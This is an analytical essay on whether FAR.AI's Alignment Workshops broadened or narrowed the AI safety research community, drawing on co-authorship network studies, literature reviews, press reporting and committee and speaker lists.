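The study searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. A paper that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. The study classified authors the same way and linked any two who had written a paper together. The author network covers the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

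Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community, but this figure seems to leave out authors who have written on both safety and ethics. The separate figures, 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors, produce the same total without them. At those rates, for every 100 links between two safety authors there are about 77 between two ethics authors and 36 across the divide, so 177 of 213 links, or 83.1%, stay within one community. Authors who have written on both subjects make up 51% of the network, so the 83.1% figure probably overstates the divide.

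Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics communities, which they take as a sign that the connection depends on a few people. But when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people have very many co-authors.

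The paper's clearest evidence of a divide is a real but moderate gap in how closely co-authorship connects people. Only 16.9% of safety and ethics authors can reach each other in five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random.

These findings can't show what effect the workshops had. Roytburg and Miller didn't know who had attended, and they left out the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, which were not yet available. They also excluded people with only one paper on these subjects, a group that includes many newcomers. The Alignment Workshop is mainly meant to reach machine learning researchers who don't work on safety, whereas the study covers people who already work on safety or ethics. Someone with FAR.AI's guest lists could use the same method to compare guests' co-authors before and after an event.

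To study what safety and ethics researchers write about each other, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score 3,536 papers and classified 95.4% as disengaged from the other field. Of the remaining 163, 59 were attempts to connect the two fields and 32 were attacks on the other side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but the 95.4% overstates how common that is, because a paper also gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, and most technical papers have no reason to.

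### What counts as AI safety

How wide the community looks also depends on who counts as a member. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, object to the common association of AI safety with existential risk. They think this association may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and lead people who doubt the existential risk to resist safety measures in general.

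To show how broad the field is, one literature review searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research and followed references from 11 influential papers. It screened nearly 2,800 papers and kept 383. The largest group was about systems that fail when their data are noisy or contain outliers. Only some of the papers dealt directly with existential risk.

The review's breadth is partly due to its search terms, which included "robust" and so brought in a great deal of ordinary engineering. The review also leaves out online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. Their search ended in November 2023, before FAR.AI had held its first Alignment Workshop. The review shows that organizers have many potential guests besides the people who worry about extinction, but it doesn't show that any event excluded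 these other researchers.

The workshop programs have become fairly broad. The San Diego workshop had talks on privacy, the quality of benchmarks and democracy. But FAR.AI still describes the purpose of the workshops more narrowly on its pages for London and Seoul, as better understanding the risks from artificial general intelligence. A researcher who makes medical software more reliable might be a good guest but conclude from that description that the workshops are not for them.

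Atoosa Kasirzadeh spoke in Santa Cruz before the review came out and served on the San Diego program committee afterwards, so the organizers were willing to let a critic of the field's narrow image help plan an event. She was hardly an outsider by then, since Schmidt Sciences had funded her work on the review.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a more closed community. They argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good), the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They also argue that building the community and producing research reinforce each other. They imagine a student who joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and takes a job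 at an AI company, where the forums continue to shape the student's work.

Ahmed and colleagues studied four parts of this community: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They did not study workshops, but their argument gives a reason to look closely at them, because the same organizers choose both the attendees and the research they hear about. But some attendees come from theoretical computer science or a government regulator, and they may have reached the subject by a very different route from the imagined student.

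### The case that the events opened the field

Alignment had a poor reputation among academics before these events began. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger says that until quite recently most academics considered it "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A curious but wary professor would probably have found it easier to attend a workshop during NeurIPS week, with Bengio as keynote speaker, than to join an online forum.

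Safety researchers outside universities were also keeping to themselves. When Krueger asked some of them why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, one answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." At an Alignment Workshop they spend a day or two with people who don't work with them, and most of the speakers are new each time. Kimin Lee of KAIST gave a lightning talk in Santa Cruz in 2024 and was on the committee for Seoul less than two years later. An open series would ideally treat a good speaker from a country with few safety researchers this way.

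The main problem with this case is that AI safety was growing quickly anyway. Applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in universities. Any workshop would have found new speakers in a growing field, and many professors would have become interested without an invitation.

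The workshops may have sped this up, particularly in early 2023, when fewer senior researchers took alignment seriously. But no established researcher seems to have said publicly that they took up alignment because of an Alignment Workshop. The most specific account of this kind is Aaron Tucker's, about the 2018 unconference.

### The case that the events kept it closed

Transformer's article describes a field in which the workshops could easily reinforce existing ties, though it doesn't discuss the workshops themselves. Many funders and researchers live and work close together in Berkeley, San Francisco and London, and some share homes or are couples. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a new research team, said that taking someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger. A workshop host choosing from many short forms has the same reason to favor people they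 know.

The makeup of the committees gives this some support. FAR.AI has named five of them. Excluding Gleave, they had 17 places, 11 of which went to people who had spoken at an earlier workshop. Those 11 include all four of Gleave's colleagues on the Santa Cruz committee: Dragan, Dawn Song, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Robert Trager. The people who help plan the workshops are therefore largely people the organizers already know.

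A closed circle can also produce worse research. Transformer reports complaints from natural language processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability ignore academic work and rediscover existing methods. It also quotes a paper that makes Summerfield's comparison with ape language research and warns of "groupthink" because a small, overlapping set of authors produces most of the claims about scheming. If the same people also choose the speakers and guests, everyone in the room may miss the same mistake.

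The speaker lists answer part of this criticism well. The Santa Cruz committee consisted entirely of familiar people, but 24 of the 32 speakers on its program were new. Summerfield gave a main talk in London. Much of Transformer's criticism is that safety researchers avoid academic machine learning, but the Alignment Workshop has repeatedly brought them to the cities where academics were meeting, with many professors on the program.

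The reply is weaker on the guests, who were most of the people at each workshop. There is no public information on how many of them were new or how they got their places. Varied speakers could have addressed much the same audience each time, or the same well-known speakers could have addressed a room full of new people.

### Established researchers, students and critics

The evidence that the events widened the community is strongest for people who already had careers. The first workshop was for leading machine learning researchers, and later programs added regulators, biosecurity specialists and people from more companies. An accomplished scientist from a related field seems to have had a reasonable chance of getting in, and even of speaking.

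Students are harder to identify in the record because FAR.AI doesn't consistently give speakers' career stages, though Joachim Schaeffer of MATS gave a lightning talk in London. Lim got a place as a newcomer, but most of the fellows who applied from her program did not. Many students would also have struggled to pay the prices reported for San Diego. The socials were easier to get into.

There is a reasonable argument for putting established researchers first, since AI safety no longer lacks interested students. According to Transformer, MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, and demand for advisers has already led some academics to take up interpretability. A professor who decides to supervise alignment work could open the field to more students over a career than the workshop could by inviting one student. But this depends on professors changing what they supervise, and FAR.AI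 has published nothing about whether its guests did.

Some critics who think safety researchers use poor methods or neglect important harms have spoken at the events, and one joined a committee. But the speaker lists include no one who thinks safety research as a whole distracts from more urgent problems. Organizers can fairly say that a technical workshop would get little done if participants had to justify holding it every time. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also accept that it may be better for safety and ethics researchers to remain separate communities, so that each can pursue its own questions.

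Still, inviting a few such critics would take the organizers little effort. Roytburg and Miller recommend workshops that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together, which would be a big change for an event with no call for papers. FAR.AI could start by giving one long session at each workshop to someone who thinks its agenda is mistaken, having a safety researcher reply, and publishing the recording.
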